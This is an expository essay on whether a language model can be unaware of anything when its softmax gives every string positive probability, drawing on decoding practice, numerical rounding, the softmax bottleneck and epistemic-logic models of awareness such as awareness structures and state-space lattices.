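# Whether a language model can be unaware of anything when it gives every string some probability

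## The argument that a language model cannot be unaware of anything

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to text, and the large language models behind today's chatbots write their answers by drawing from those probabilities one small piece at a time. In logic and economics, an agent is unaware of a possibility when the agent does not conceive of it at all. A standard language model gives every string of text a probability above zero, including strings about things that nobody had thought of when people wrote the text it learned from, so it seems to conceive of every possibility. Yet chatbots sometimes overlook obvious options, which suggests that this argument has a flaw, though the flaw is not easy to find.

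### Doubt, disbelief and unawareness

Suppose three people are each thinking of buying shares in the same firm. A share is worth $100, and a lawsuit against the firm would reduce that by $20. The first buyer thinks a lawsuit is unlikely but gives it a one in ten chance, so values a share at $98. The second has talked to the firm's lawyers, is sure that nobody will sue, and values a share at $100. The third also values a share at $100, but because they have never thought of a lawsuit.

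Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, a short survey of the field, uses a firm with the same figures and distinguishes unawareness, a lack of conception, from ordinary ignorance, a lack of information. Schipper compares unawareness with risk and ambiguity, an older distinction that economists owe to Frank Knight. Under risk, a decision maker can conceive of every relevant event and assign probabilities to them. Under ambiguity, the decision maker can still conceive of every relevant event but has trouble assigning the probabilities. Under unawareness, the decision maker cannot conceive of some of the relevant events. The first two buyers can both conceive of the lawsuit, and differ only in the probability they give it.

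In everyday use, "aware" is looser than this. A driver who says "I was aware of the red light" usually means that they knew it was red. In the technical sense, the driver would only need to have the possibility of a red light in mind, and could still wrongly believe that the light was green.

The second and third buyers are easy to confuse because they pay the same price. If someone asks them about lawsuits, though, the second already believes there will be none, while the third has no opinion either way and has to start thinking. Li (2008) points out in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability* that whoever gives an event probability zero must give its negation probability one, whereas a person who is unaware of the event is also unaware of its negation.

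### How a language model assigns probabilities

The first step in running a language model is to cut the text into tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in the standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, as words or parts of words. Most tokens in English correspond to words, while those in German tend to be smaller. For example, the textbook splits *Trägheit* ("inertia") into three tokens. A model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can use.

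Given some text, the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, the logits, can be any real numbers, positive or negative. To turn them into probabilities the model applies a function called the softmax. If $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, then

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)},$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential function makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one.

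Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words *all*, *the*, *your* and *that* have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A fifth word that fits very badly, with a logit of −10, would have a probability of about six in a million. A lower logit would make that probability smaller, but no finite logit would make it zero, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero.

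The probability of a longer string comes from multiplication. In the textbook's illustration *all* has probability 0.44, and once the model has added *all* to the text, *the* has probability 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" as the next two words is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. To get the probability of a complete string, one more factor is necessary. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) gives the full formula for a string $\sigma$ made of symbols $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_T$:

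$$p(\sigma) = p(\text{EOS} \mid \sigma)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(\sigma_t \mid \sigma_{<t}).$$

Here $\sigma_{<t}$ is everything before position $t$, and EOS is a special end-of-sequence symbol. Without the EOS factor, the product would be the probability that the output *begins* with the string. From here on, "string probability" means the complete product. A twenty-token string whose tokens each have a one in a thousand chance has a probability of at most $10^{-60}$, which is tiny but still positive, because a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive.

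All of this concerns the network's output. Between the input tokens and the logits are many layers of computation, and the numbers in those layers are the model's hidden activations. They matter here because a model might carry information in them that never appears in its text, or might produce text about something even though its activations contain little information about it.

Researchers often read a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from them alone. In its simplest form, a probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a translation model that takes in English or French. To find out whether its first hidden layer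 carries information about the input's language, a researcher records that layer's activations for many inputs, labels each one, and trains the probe. If the probe's error settles at a low value, the information is there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that an accurate probe does not show that the model itself uses the information, and that an inaccurate one may mean either that the information is missing or that the probe was too simple to extract it.

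### The argument

The case against unawareness in language models can now go into three premises and a conclusion.

1. The softmax gives every string a probability above zero.
2. For any possibility, some string states it.
3. To be unaware of a possibility is to give it no probability.

Therefore the model is unaware of nothing.

An example shows what the argument implies. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained only on text from before 1931, and includes Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent among the later inventions that could be used to test such a model's inventiveness. The word "helicopter" and the hope of building one are both older than the patent, so a real archive from the period would contain some of each. The example assumes that this model's training text contains neither.

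The sentence "The surgeon arrived by helicopter" is a string, so by the first premise it has a positive probability. It states a possibility that involves helicopters. By the third premise, the model is therefore not unaware of that possibility, although its training data never described a helicopter. The same reasoning applies to an untrained network with random weights, because its softmax outputs are also all positive. This strange result is a good reason to look for a faulty premise, although there is some support for each one.

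The first is close to a mathematical result. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) states it as follows: if the logits are finite and nothing masks the softmax, every finite completion that the generation rules permit has positive probability. These conditions usually hold, but they can fail, for instance when a decoding method discards unlikely tokens before drawing one. Training also discourages zero probabilities. The usual training objective penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and that penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Sparse Text Generation* (Martins, Marinho and Martins, 2020) points out that a single zero on a word that does occur makes perplexity, the standard measure of a model's fit to a text, infinite for the entire sample. The pre-1931 model provides an example. Levine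 and colleagues computed how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to it. The averages rose for events after 1930 but stayed finite, whereas even one description with probability zero would have made an average infinite.

The flexibility of tokens supports the second premise. A model whose vocabulary includes parts of words can spell words that were in no training text, so the pre-1931 model can produce "helicopter" piece by piece even if it has no single token for it. It could also describe a helicopter without using the word, as "a flying machine that rises straight up beneath a turning screw". There may be possibilities that no finite string of text describes, but anyone who offered a specific one as a counterexample would have to describe it in a finite string.

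The third premise is the least secure, but the example of the share buyers shows why people accept it. The buyer who is certain that there will be no lawsuit and the buyer who has never thought of one both offer $100. Li reports that economists often ask whether unawareness is observationally the same as full awareness with a belief of probability zero. An agent cannot take account of cases it has not conceived of, and a rational agent ignores cases to which it gives no chance, so neither will bet on them. Several economic models represent unaware agents as agents who assign zero. If that is a fair way to represent unawareness, then a system that never assigns zero is not unaware of anything.

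The meaning of "probability" also changes between the premises. In the first, it means the chance that the model produces a given string, while in the third it means something more like a credence, a degree of belief that something is true. A model could be quite likely to write "The surgeon arrived by helicopter" in a story without having any degree of belief that a surgeon ever did. The conclusion follows only if a positive probability of the first kind guarantees one of the second kind, and none of the three premises establishes that it does.

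### Where else unawareness might lie

If the pre-1931 model is unaware of the helicopter, its unawareness must be something other than a zero in its output. Every description of a helicopter might be so improbable that none would appear in any practical number of sampled answers. Or the model might be able to spell "helicopter" but have no internal representation of the machine, in the sense that nothing in its hidden activations varies with the idea in a way that later computation uses. Or the model might have all it needs to think of a machine that hovers, yet plan the rescue of a climber from a ledge without the idea ever coming up in its reasoning.

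How to improve a model's answer depends on which of these accounts is right. Suppose someone asks the model how to get sailors off a wreck in a storm, and its answer discusses lifeboats and rocket lines but not rescue from the air. If the model considered a hovering machine and rejected it, perhaps because it judged every engine too heavy, the remedy is evidence about engines. If the idea did not come up, such evidence would not be the obvious remedy, and it may be enough to mention that a machine could hover. If the model has no representation of a hovering machine, mentioning the word "helicopter" will probably do little, and the model would need an explanation or further training. If the model can produce the idea but gives it a very low probability, sampling more answers or rewording the question might bring it out.

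Decision theory gives some support for the difference in remedy, though the work concerns human decision makers. Li distinguishes factual information, which an agent can use to identify the actual situation among those it already has in mind, from the discovery of a situation it had not conceived of. Factual information leaves the relative odds among the remaining situations unchanged, but a discovery can change them, because the new situation may be connected with the old ones in ways the agent could not have taken into account. Li's example of unawareness is the insurance industry of the 1970s, when most companies had no idea that lead-based paint harmed people and later paid out millions of dollars in compensation. An insurer that had considered the danger and judged it negligible would have needed better toxicology. For the companies Li describes, someone first had to ask whether paint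 could make people ill, and the companies would then have had reason to review policies they had priced without considering that risk.

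## What the softmax guarantees, and where exact zeros arise

The argument's first premise is that the softmax gives every string a probability above zero. This can be proved in two lines, and the proof also gives a lower bound on the probability. Yet the systems people use routinely produce exact zeros. Whether any of those zeros could count as unawareness depends on where they come from.

### A floor under every token

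Suppose the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the logits span a range $R$, so that the highest exceeds the lowest by $R$. The numerator of the softmax is then at least $e^{z_{\min}}$ for every token, and the denominator is a sum of $V$ terms that are each at most $e^{z_{\max}}$. Therefore

$$p_k \ge \frac{e^{z_{\min}}}{V e^{z_{\max}}} = \frac{e^{-R}}{V}.$$

If the range is at most $R$ at every step, a string of $n$ tokens, counting the end-of-sequence token, has a probability of at least $(e^{-R}/V)^n$.

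With $R = 60$ and $V = 100{,}000$, the floor for one token is about $9 \times 10^{-32}$. For a string of twenty tokens it is about $10^{-621}$, which is too small to store as an ordinary 64-bit number, so programs add the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying them. The bound is also very loose, because a string would reach it only if each of its tokens had the lowest score while all the other tokens in the vocabulary tied for the highest.

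Many systems divide the logits by a number called the temperature before they apply the softmax. A temperature below one sharpens the distribution, making likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely, but as *Sparse Communication via Mixed Distributions* (2021) points out, it never gives a zero. At a temperature of 0.5, the logit range of 60 becomes 120, and the floor falls to about $8 \times 10^{-58}$.

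Training does not reach zero either, even when zero would be the right answer. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, analyse a simplified case in which one context has $k$ equally likely next tokens and the rest of the vocabulary never follows it. Training widens the gap $\Delta$ between the logits of the two groups, and the training time $t$ needed for a given gap is

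$$t = \frac{k^2}{V}\left(e^{\Delta} - 1\right) + \frac{k(V-k)}{V}\,\Delta.$$

Once the gap is large, the exponential term dominates, so each further unit of gap multiplies the total training time by about 2.7. The gap keeps growing as long as training continues, but it is finite whenever training stops.

### Infinite strings

The proof covers only finite strings. The probability of an infinite string is a product of infinitely many factors, which can be zero even if every factor is positive. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a fair coin tossed forever. Each infinite sequence of heads and tails has probability zero, although one of them must occur.

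This matters for language models because some could go on generating forever. Such a model puts part of its probability on infinite strings, so the probabilities of all finite strings add up to less than one. A model is *tight* if generation ends with probability one.

A model can have some chance of stopping at every step and still not be tight. Du and colleagues show this with a small recurrent network, a type that reads text one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. At each step, it either writes the letter *a* or stops. After $t$ letters, its chance of stopping is $1/(e^t + 1)$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 after one letter, 0.12 after two and 0.05 after three. These chances shrink so fast that the network may never stop. The finite strings get about 0.702 of the probability, and the remaining 0.298 belongs to an endless run of *a*'s. In a second network, the chance of stopping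 shrinks more slowly, from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on. This network is tight because its chance of still running after $T$ steps is $1/(T+1)$, which goes to zero.

Du and colleagues also prove that Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, are tight whenever their depth is fixed. Their logits stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets, so a single $R$ works for every step, and the end-of-sequence token always has probability at least $c = e^{-R}/V$. The chance that the model is still running after $t$ steps is therefore at most $(1-c)^t$, which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. A model can fail to be tight without contradicting the first premise. In the network that may never stop, each finite run of *a*'s still has a positive probability.

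### Strings the vocabulary can spell

The softmax guarantees a nonzero probability only for text that the vocabulary's tokens can form. Some older models had a vocabulary of whole words and could not produce a word that was missing from it. Martins and colleagues note that when such a word appeared in a test, researchers usually counted the probability of an "unknown word" token instead of recording a zero. A vocabulary that includes every possible byte avoids the problem, because computers store all text as sequences of bytes.

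With such vocabularies, many different token sequences can usually spell the same text. GPT-2 has a single token for "the", and its tokenizer always uses that token for the string, but the tokens "th" and "e" produce the same three letters. Even the short string "Hello, world" has hundreds of encodings. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the encoding that the tokenizer produces the canonical encoding. The others never occur in the training data, however much of it there is, but a softmax model still gives each of them a positive probability. The full probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it.

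### Zeros that the decoder adds

The decoder is the program that picks tokens using the network's output. It can remove a token by *masking* it, which means replacing its logit with minus infinity. The exponential turns this into exactly zero. Developers use masks to make a model's output fit a format. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program works out at each step which tokens could continue a valid output, such as a well-formed table or a piece of code, and masks the rest. If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", then "helicopter" has probability zero, whatever logit the network gave it.

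Vieira and colleagues remove the non-canonical encodings in the same way. One of their methods does this while the model is running, without further training, and the restricted model fits held-out text better than the original.

Truncation is a second way to create zeros. Top-$k$ sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and drops the others. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. The decoder then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. The table below shows the results for the textbook example from the previous section, with four possible words after "So long and thanks for". The last column is for sparsemax, an alternative to the softmax.

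| Word | Logit | Softmax | Top-2 | Nucleus, 0.9 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *all* | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| *the* | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| *your* | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| *that* | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Decoders truncate because text sampled from the full softmax tends to become incoherent. Each very unlikely word is rarely chosen, but there are so many of them that some do get chosen. Martins and colleagues stress that truncation happens only at decoding time and that training uses the full softmax. They also say that researchers tend to generate text from a network's truncated distribution, which contains zeros, but report perplexity for the same network's full distribution, which doesn't.

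### Zeros that training can shape

Sparsemax produces zeros independently of the decoder. It subtracts the same amount from every logit and sets negative results to zero, with the amount set so that the rest sum to one. In the table the amount is 0.55, which gives *all* a probability of 0.65, *the* 0.35, and the other two zero. The entmax family of functions covers the range between softmax and sparsemax.

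Martins and colleagues trained language models with entmax and a loss function designed for it, so the networks learned from data how many words to rule out in each context. Human raters found the resulting stories and conversations more engaging and coherent than those from other sampling methods. The theoretical paper *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) treats the softmax's positive probability for every string as a limitation, and uses sparsemax to construct models that give some strings zero probability.

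Even a model that can assign zero probability cannot always assign it to the right strings. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove this for models that, like today's, compute the probability of one symbol at a time. For some sets of strings, a simple program can quickly check whether a string belongs, but no such model of manageable size gives positive probability to every string in the set and zero to all others. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity.

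### Zeros from rounding and from random numbers

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a very small exponential can come out as zero. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, and anything below half of that rounds to zero, as $e^{-x}$ does once $x$ exceeds about 104. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) measured the thresholds in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, at 103.28 for 32-bit numbers and 92.19 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format.

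Standard implementations of the softmax first subtract the highest logit from every logit. This keeps numbers from getting too large but, as Schröder and colleagues note, not from getting too small. In 32-bit arithmetic, a token whose logit is 104 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero. The logits in the earlier example have a range of only 60, so no probability rounds to zero. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the range to 120, and the lowest token's probability then rounds to zero.

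That zero disappears if the program computes the logarithm of the probability directly. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) analyses formulas that subtract the logarithm of the softmax's denominator from each logit. For the token whose logit is 120 below the highest, the result is −120 or somewhat less, which the program can store easily.

Rounding also creates zeros inside the network. Transformers use a softmax to set how much each position in a text draws on earlier positions, a mechanism called attention. Some models apply a penalty to attention that grows with distance, which makes the weights on distant positions so small that they round to zero. Schröder and colleagues calculate that, in one typical setup, the penalty alone would zero about 36% of the attention weights at the 2,048th token of a text. These zeros could matter more than a zero in the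 output, since they block information from reaching later computation. But when the researchers trained small models with the penalty capped to prevent this rounding, scores on standard benchmarks and on tests of retrieving information from a long text did not change.

Exact zeros can also come from the random numbers that a decoder uses to draw a token. JAX, a numerical computing library from Google, adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is distributed so that each token should be picked with its softmax probability. But the computer can produce only finitely many different random numbers, so the noise has a maximum, and a token whose logit is too far below the highest can never be picked. According to the library's documentation, 32-bit sampling is biased for events with a probability below about $10^{-7}$. A "high" mode lowers this limit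 to about $10^{-14}$ and roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling. Both limits are far above the floor of $9 \times 10^{-32}$, so a token can have a positive probability that the sampler cannot reproduce.

### Tokens that can never rank first

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a token that never ranks first never appears. In some networks, certain tokens cannot rank first in any context.

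The reason is geometric. A model's last layer stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. To get the token's logit, the model multiplies this vector entry by entry with the hidden activations and adds up the results. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, and three tokens have the vectors (0, 2), (−2, −1) and (2, −1), which form the corners of a triangle. A fourth token has the vector (0, 0), which is the average of the other three. Its logit is therefore always the average of their logits and cannot exceed the largest of them. The fourth token can tie for the highest logit but never have the highest alone. Its probability is at most 1/4 but never zero, so ordinary sampling can still produce it.

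The same thing can happen in a real model when a token's vector lies inside the shape that the other vectors span. This is possible because the vocabulary is much larger than the number of entries in each vector. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, tested 150 public models, most with vectors of 256 to 1,024 entries. They found such tokens in 13 models, all of them for translation, and in none of the seven language models. They did not expect this to harm translations, because the affected tokens were mostly rare and noisy vocabulary entries.

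These tokens are an extreme result of the softmax bottleneck. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) shows that if the hidden vectors have too few entries for the variety of distributions in the language, the model's probabilities must be wrong in at least one context. The bottleneck restricts which combinations of probabilities a model can give, but it never forces a probability to be zero.

More recent work suggests that this restriction is mild for the most likely tokens. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, show that even a last layer with random weights can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens. Zucchet and colleagues show that vectors with $2k$ entries are enough for any distribution that is uniform over $k$ tokens, if the rest of the network supplies ideal activations, so 4,096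 entries would be enough for 2,048 equally likely next tokens. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares models with the frequencies of next tokens in their training data. An otherwise unconstrained approximation with the same bottleneck as a 2.8-billion-parameter model came far closer to those frequencies than any of the trained models, though this may not hold for larger samples of contexts.

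A model does not always learn what it can represent. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that two entries per vector are enough to give the correct next token its right probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. They then trained a network with 576 entries per vector on an artificial language in which every text repeats one symbol. It learned the pattern with a vocabulary of about a thousand symbols, but with 131,072 it failed at every learning rate they tried. They attribute the failure to the last layer, which passes back only a small part of the training signal. The failed network's softmax still gives every symbol a probability above zero, so there are no zeros to show what it did not learn.

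### The same network with and without zeros

Suppose the pre-1931 model is answering the question about sailors on a wreck, and at some point the first token of "helicopter" ranks 5,000th. The probability of "helicopter" at that point is exactly zero if the decoder keeps only the top 50 tokens, and positive if the user turns truncation off. The network's weights are the same in both cases, as are its activations and logits for the text so far. If a zero probability meant the model was unaware, changing a decoder setting could make it unaware of helicopters, and switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic could sometimes make it aware of them.

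A modern language model can give a word zero probability without being unaware of what it means. When a mask limits the model to "yes" or "no", it gives "helicopter" zero probability, but it can explain how a helicopter works once the mask is removed. Unawareness is supposed to depend on what the model conceives of, and masks, truncation and rounding can change which strings get zero probability without changing anything the network has learned.

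Models trained with sparsemax or entmax are an exception because their zeros depend on what they learned, but each zero applies only to one token in one position. A model that rules out *your* after "So long and thanks for" may give it a high probability after "Please wash". The model has the word in its vocabulary but excludes it there, which is more like being sure that nobody will sue the firm than like never having thought of a lawsuit.

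## What epistemic logic means by awareness

None of the zeros described so far matches the share buyer who has never thought of a lawsuit. Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies knowledge and belief, can describe that buyer without using probability, by separating what an agent is aware of from what the agent considers possible.

### Implicit and explicit knowledge

Standard epistemic logic starts with a set of states, and every basic proposition is either true or false in each state. An accessibility relation links each state to the states that an agent considers possible there. The agent knows a proposition if it is true in all of those states.

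This definition gives agents far too much knowledge, because it implies that they know every logical truth and every logical consequence of what they know. For example, a buyer who knows that a share costs $100 also knows that either it costs $100 or someone will sue the firm, because the second statement is true in every state where the first is. But the buyer may never have thought of a lawsuit.

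Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed a remedy, and published a full version in 1988. They wanted a logic for people and machines with limited reasoning abilities, and one of their models requires an agent to be aware of a concept before having beliefs about it. The model, now known as an awareness structure, gives the agent an awareness set at each state, which is a list of formulas. As Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, explain, this allows two kinds of knowledge. The symbols vary from paper to paper, but the definitions are:

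- $L\varphi$, "the agent implicitly knows $\varphi$", is true in a state if $\varphi$ is true in every state accessible from it.
- $A\varphi$, "the agent is aware of $\varphi$", is true in a state if $\varphi$ is in the agent's awareness set there.
- $K\varphi$, "the agent explicitly knows $\varphi$", is true in a state if $L\varphi$ and $A\varphi$ are both true there.

The buyer implicitly knows that either the share costs $100 or someone will sue, but does not know it explicitly, because that formula is not in the buyer's awareness set.

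The model puts no restrictions on awareness sets. A modeller could include every formula whose basic propositions the agent is familiar with, or only those whose truth the agent can work out within a certain time. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, points out that the set could also depend on word order. People often stop reading search results once they find a good one, so an agent might be aware of "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" but not of "$\psi$ and $\varphi$".

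### The owner and the buyer

Schipper illustrates awareness structures with a trade in shares. The firm is the one from the first section, at $100 a share, and a lawsuit would again take $20 off each share. The owner has thought of the lawsuit but does not know whether it will happen. A potential buyer has not thought of the lawsuit, but has thought of a new use for the firm's product, which would add $20 to each share. The buyer does not know whether anyone will discover this use, and the owner has never thought of it. Each knows what the other is unaware of.

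Let $\ell$ stand for the lawsuit and $n$ for the innovation. There are four states, one for each combination of truth values for $\ell$ and $n$. Neither person has any information about which state is real, so in every state each considers all four possible. The owner's awareness set contains only formulas that mention $\ell$ and not $n$, and the buyer's contains only formulas that mention $n$ and not $\ell$.

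The owner does not know whether there will be a lawsuit, because $\ell$ is true in two of the accessible states and false in the other two. But the owner explicitly knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. The buyer is unaware of it in all four states, and the formula for this, $\neg A_{\text{buyer}}\,\ell$, is in the owner's awareness set because $\ell$ is its only atomic proposition.

By the same calculation, the owner implicitly knows that they are unaware of the innovation, because they are unaware of it in all four states. This knowledge is not explicit, because the formula $\neg A_{\text{owner}}\,n$ mentions $n$. Schipper finds such knowledge hard to interpret, and compares it to Isaac Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity without being aware of it. Some authors describe implicit knowledge as what the agent would know on becoming aware. Schipper rejects this description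 because becoming aware of something may change the agent's state of mind, and the agent might then lose the earlier implicit knowledge.

An awareness structure also describes the situation from outside. Showing the buyer the four states would make the buyer aware of the lawsuit.

### The usual conditions

Most of the literature restricts awareness sets. The table gives five common conditions, where $U\varphi$ ("the agent is unaware of $\varphi$") abbreviates $\neg A\varphi$.

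| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | $A\varphi \leftrightarrow A\neg\varphi$ | An agent is aware of a proposition exactly when aware of its negation. |
| Generated by primitive propositions | $A\varphi \leftrightarrow \bigwedge_{p \in \mathrm{At}(\varphi)} Ap$ | An agent is aware of a formula exactly when aware of every basic proposition in it. |
| Plausibility | $U\varphi \rightarrow (\neg K\varphi \wedge \neg K\neg K\varphi)$ | An unaware agent does not know the proposition, and does not know that they do not know it. |
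| KU introspection | $\neg KU\varphi$ | An agent never knows that they are unaware of a specific proposition. |
| AU reflection | $U\varphi \rightarrow UU\varphi$ | An agent who is unaware of a proposition is also unaware of being unaware of it. |

Symmetry means that an agent who is aware of a proposition is also aware of its negation. This separates awareness from knowledge, since nobody can know both. Generation by primitive propositions means that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when they are aware of every primitive proposition in it, so word order has no effect on awareness. Schipper warns against taking this assumption for granted, because people sometimes have several thoughts and fail to connect them.

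Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, motivate plausibility with the example of someone having a house built who does not foresee that city regulations forbid a driveway where they want it. This person does not know that the regulations forbid the driveway, and if the problem never crossed their mind, it would be absurd to say they know that they don't know. KU introspection and AU reflection extend the same idea to unawareness itself. A person may know that they are unaware of something, but knowing what it is would make them aware of it.

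Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini went further in 1994 and defined awareness in terms of knowledge:

$$A\varphi = K\varphi \vee K\neg K\varphi.$$

An agent is aware of a proposition if and only if they know it or know that they do not know it. The owner does not know that there will be a lawsuit but knows that they do not know, so they are aware of the lawsuit. The buyer has neither kind of knowledge, so is unaware of it. Economic models usually assume negative introspection, $\neg K\varphi \rightarrow K\neg K\varphi$, which means that if an agent does not know something, they know that they do not know it. Under this assumption, the definition makes every agent aware of everything.

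Joseph Halpern proved in 2001 that this definition and the awareness set always agree in structures where accessibility divides the states into separate groups and awareness is generated by primitive propositions. Suppose the agent is aware of $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is true in every accessible state, the agent explicitly knows it. If not, then in every accessible state the agent does not know $\varphi$, because all the states in a group have the same accessible states. The agent is also aware of $\neg K\varphi$, which contains the same primitive propositions as $\varphi$, and so explicitly knows that they do not know $\varphi$. Conversely, explicit knowledge of $\varphi$ or $\neg K\varphi$ requires awareness of that formula, and therefore of $\varphi$.

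### Why one set of states is not enough

Economists usually work with events instead of formulas. An event is a set of states, so the lawsuit is the set of states in which someone sues. $K(E)$ is the set of states in which the agent knows the event $E$, $U(E)$ is the set in which the agent is unaware of it, and $\neg E$ is the set of states outside $E$. This approach has no awareness sets, which raises the question of whether it can still represent unawareness.

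One suggestion was to model unawareness with agents who violate negative introspection. Dekel and colleagues show its appeal with a story about Dr Watson with three possible states. In state $a$ a man breaks in and the dog barks, in state $b$ a dog gets in and the cat howls, and in state $c$ nobody comes and the night is silent. Watson understands the noises but draws no conclusion from silence. He therefore considers only $a$ possible in $a$, only $b$ possible in $b$, and all three possible in $c$.

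The event $\{a\}$ is that a man broke in. In $c$, Watson does not know that it happened. He also does not know that he doesn't know it, because as far as he can tell the state could be $a$, where he would know. He therefore seems to be unaware of the human intruder in $c$, and only there.

The event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is then $\{c\}$. But Watson is aware of that event. He never knows that the state is $c$, so "Watson does not know that the state is $c$" is true in all three states, and he knows anything that is true in all three. He is therefore aware of being unaware of a human intruder, which violates AU reflection.

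Dekel and colleagues prove that the trouble is general. Let $S$ be the set of all states, and assume *necessitation*, $K(S) = S$, which means that the agent always knows the event that is true in every state. If plausibility, KU introspection and AU reflection also hold for every event, then $U(E)$ is empty for every $E$, so the agent is never unaware of anything. The proof takes four lines:

1. $U(E) \subseteq U(U(E))$, by AU reflection.
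2. $U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E)))$, by plausibility, applied to the event $U(E)$.
3. $K(U(E)) = \emptyset$, by KU introspection. Therefore $\neg K(U(E)) = S$, and the right-hand side of line 2 is $\neg K(S)$.
4. $K(S) = S$, by necessitation, so $\neg K(S) = \emptyset$.

$U(E)$ is therefore contained in the empty set. In the lawsuit example, suppose the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. The buyer is then also unaware of being unaware of it, and so does not know that they don't know they are unaware. But nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a specific event, so "the buyer does not know that they are unaware of the lawsuit" is true in every state. Necessitation requires the buyer to know anything that is true in every state, including this, which contradicts the earlier step.

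The first three lines show, without using necessitation, that an agent who is unaware of some event does not know $S$. Dekel and colleagues consider two replacements for necessitation, and under either one such an agent knows nothing. The first is monotonicity, the assumption that whoever knows an event also knows any event it implies. Every event implies $S$, so an agent who does not know $S$ cannot know any event. The second is weak necessitation, which requires an agent to know $S$ only when they are aware of some event. An agent who does not know $S$ must then be unaware of every event, and so knows none.

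Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that necessitation cannot be used as an objection to models with a single set of states, because the knowledge of an agent who is really unaware of something violates it anyway. He proposes a revised condition that allows such unawareness. The result on weak necessitation implies that if any such revision keeps the other three conditions, there must be cases in which an agent is aware of some event but does not know the event that is true in every state.

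Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions. The first, which they call *real states*, is that every proposition is either true or false in every state. The second, *event sufficiency*, is that if two propositions are true in exactly the same states, the agent knows both or neither, and is unaware of both or neither. The theorem applies only to models that make both assumptions.

### Two ways out

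Awareness structures drop event sufficiency. "There will be a lawsuit or there won't" and "there will be an innovation or there won't" are both true in all four states of the trading example, so they are the same event, $S$. But the buyer is aware of the statement about innovation and not the one about lawsuits. The buyer therefore knows $S$ under one description but not the other, and line 4 of the proof does not apply.

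Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, drop real states instead. They replace the single set of states with a lattice, a collection of state spaces ordered by how much each can describe. For the firm there are four spaces:

| Vocabulary of the space | States |
|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | the four combinations |
| Lawsuit only | $\ell$, $\neg\ell$ |
| Innovation only | $n$, $\neg n$ |
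| Neither | one blank state |

To project a state from a richer space to a poorer one, we delete the vocabulary that the poorer space lacks. For instance, the state with an innovation and no lawsuit projects to $n$ in the innovation-only space. An event consists of some states in one space together with every state in a richer space that projects to one of them. The lawsuit event therefore has three members: $\ell$ in the lawsuit-only space and the two states with a lawsuit in the richest space. Its negation also has three members. The other three states, $n$, $\neg n$ and the blank state, belong to neither because their spaces have no vocabulary for a lawsuit.

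In this model, what an agent is unaware of depends on which space contains the states the agent considers possible. In each of the four richest states, the buyer considers only the states $n$ and $\neg n$ possible. Neither state can describe a lawsuit, so the buyer is unaware of it.

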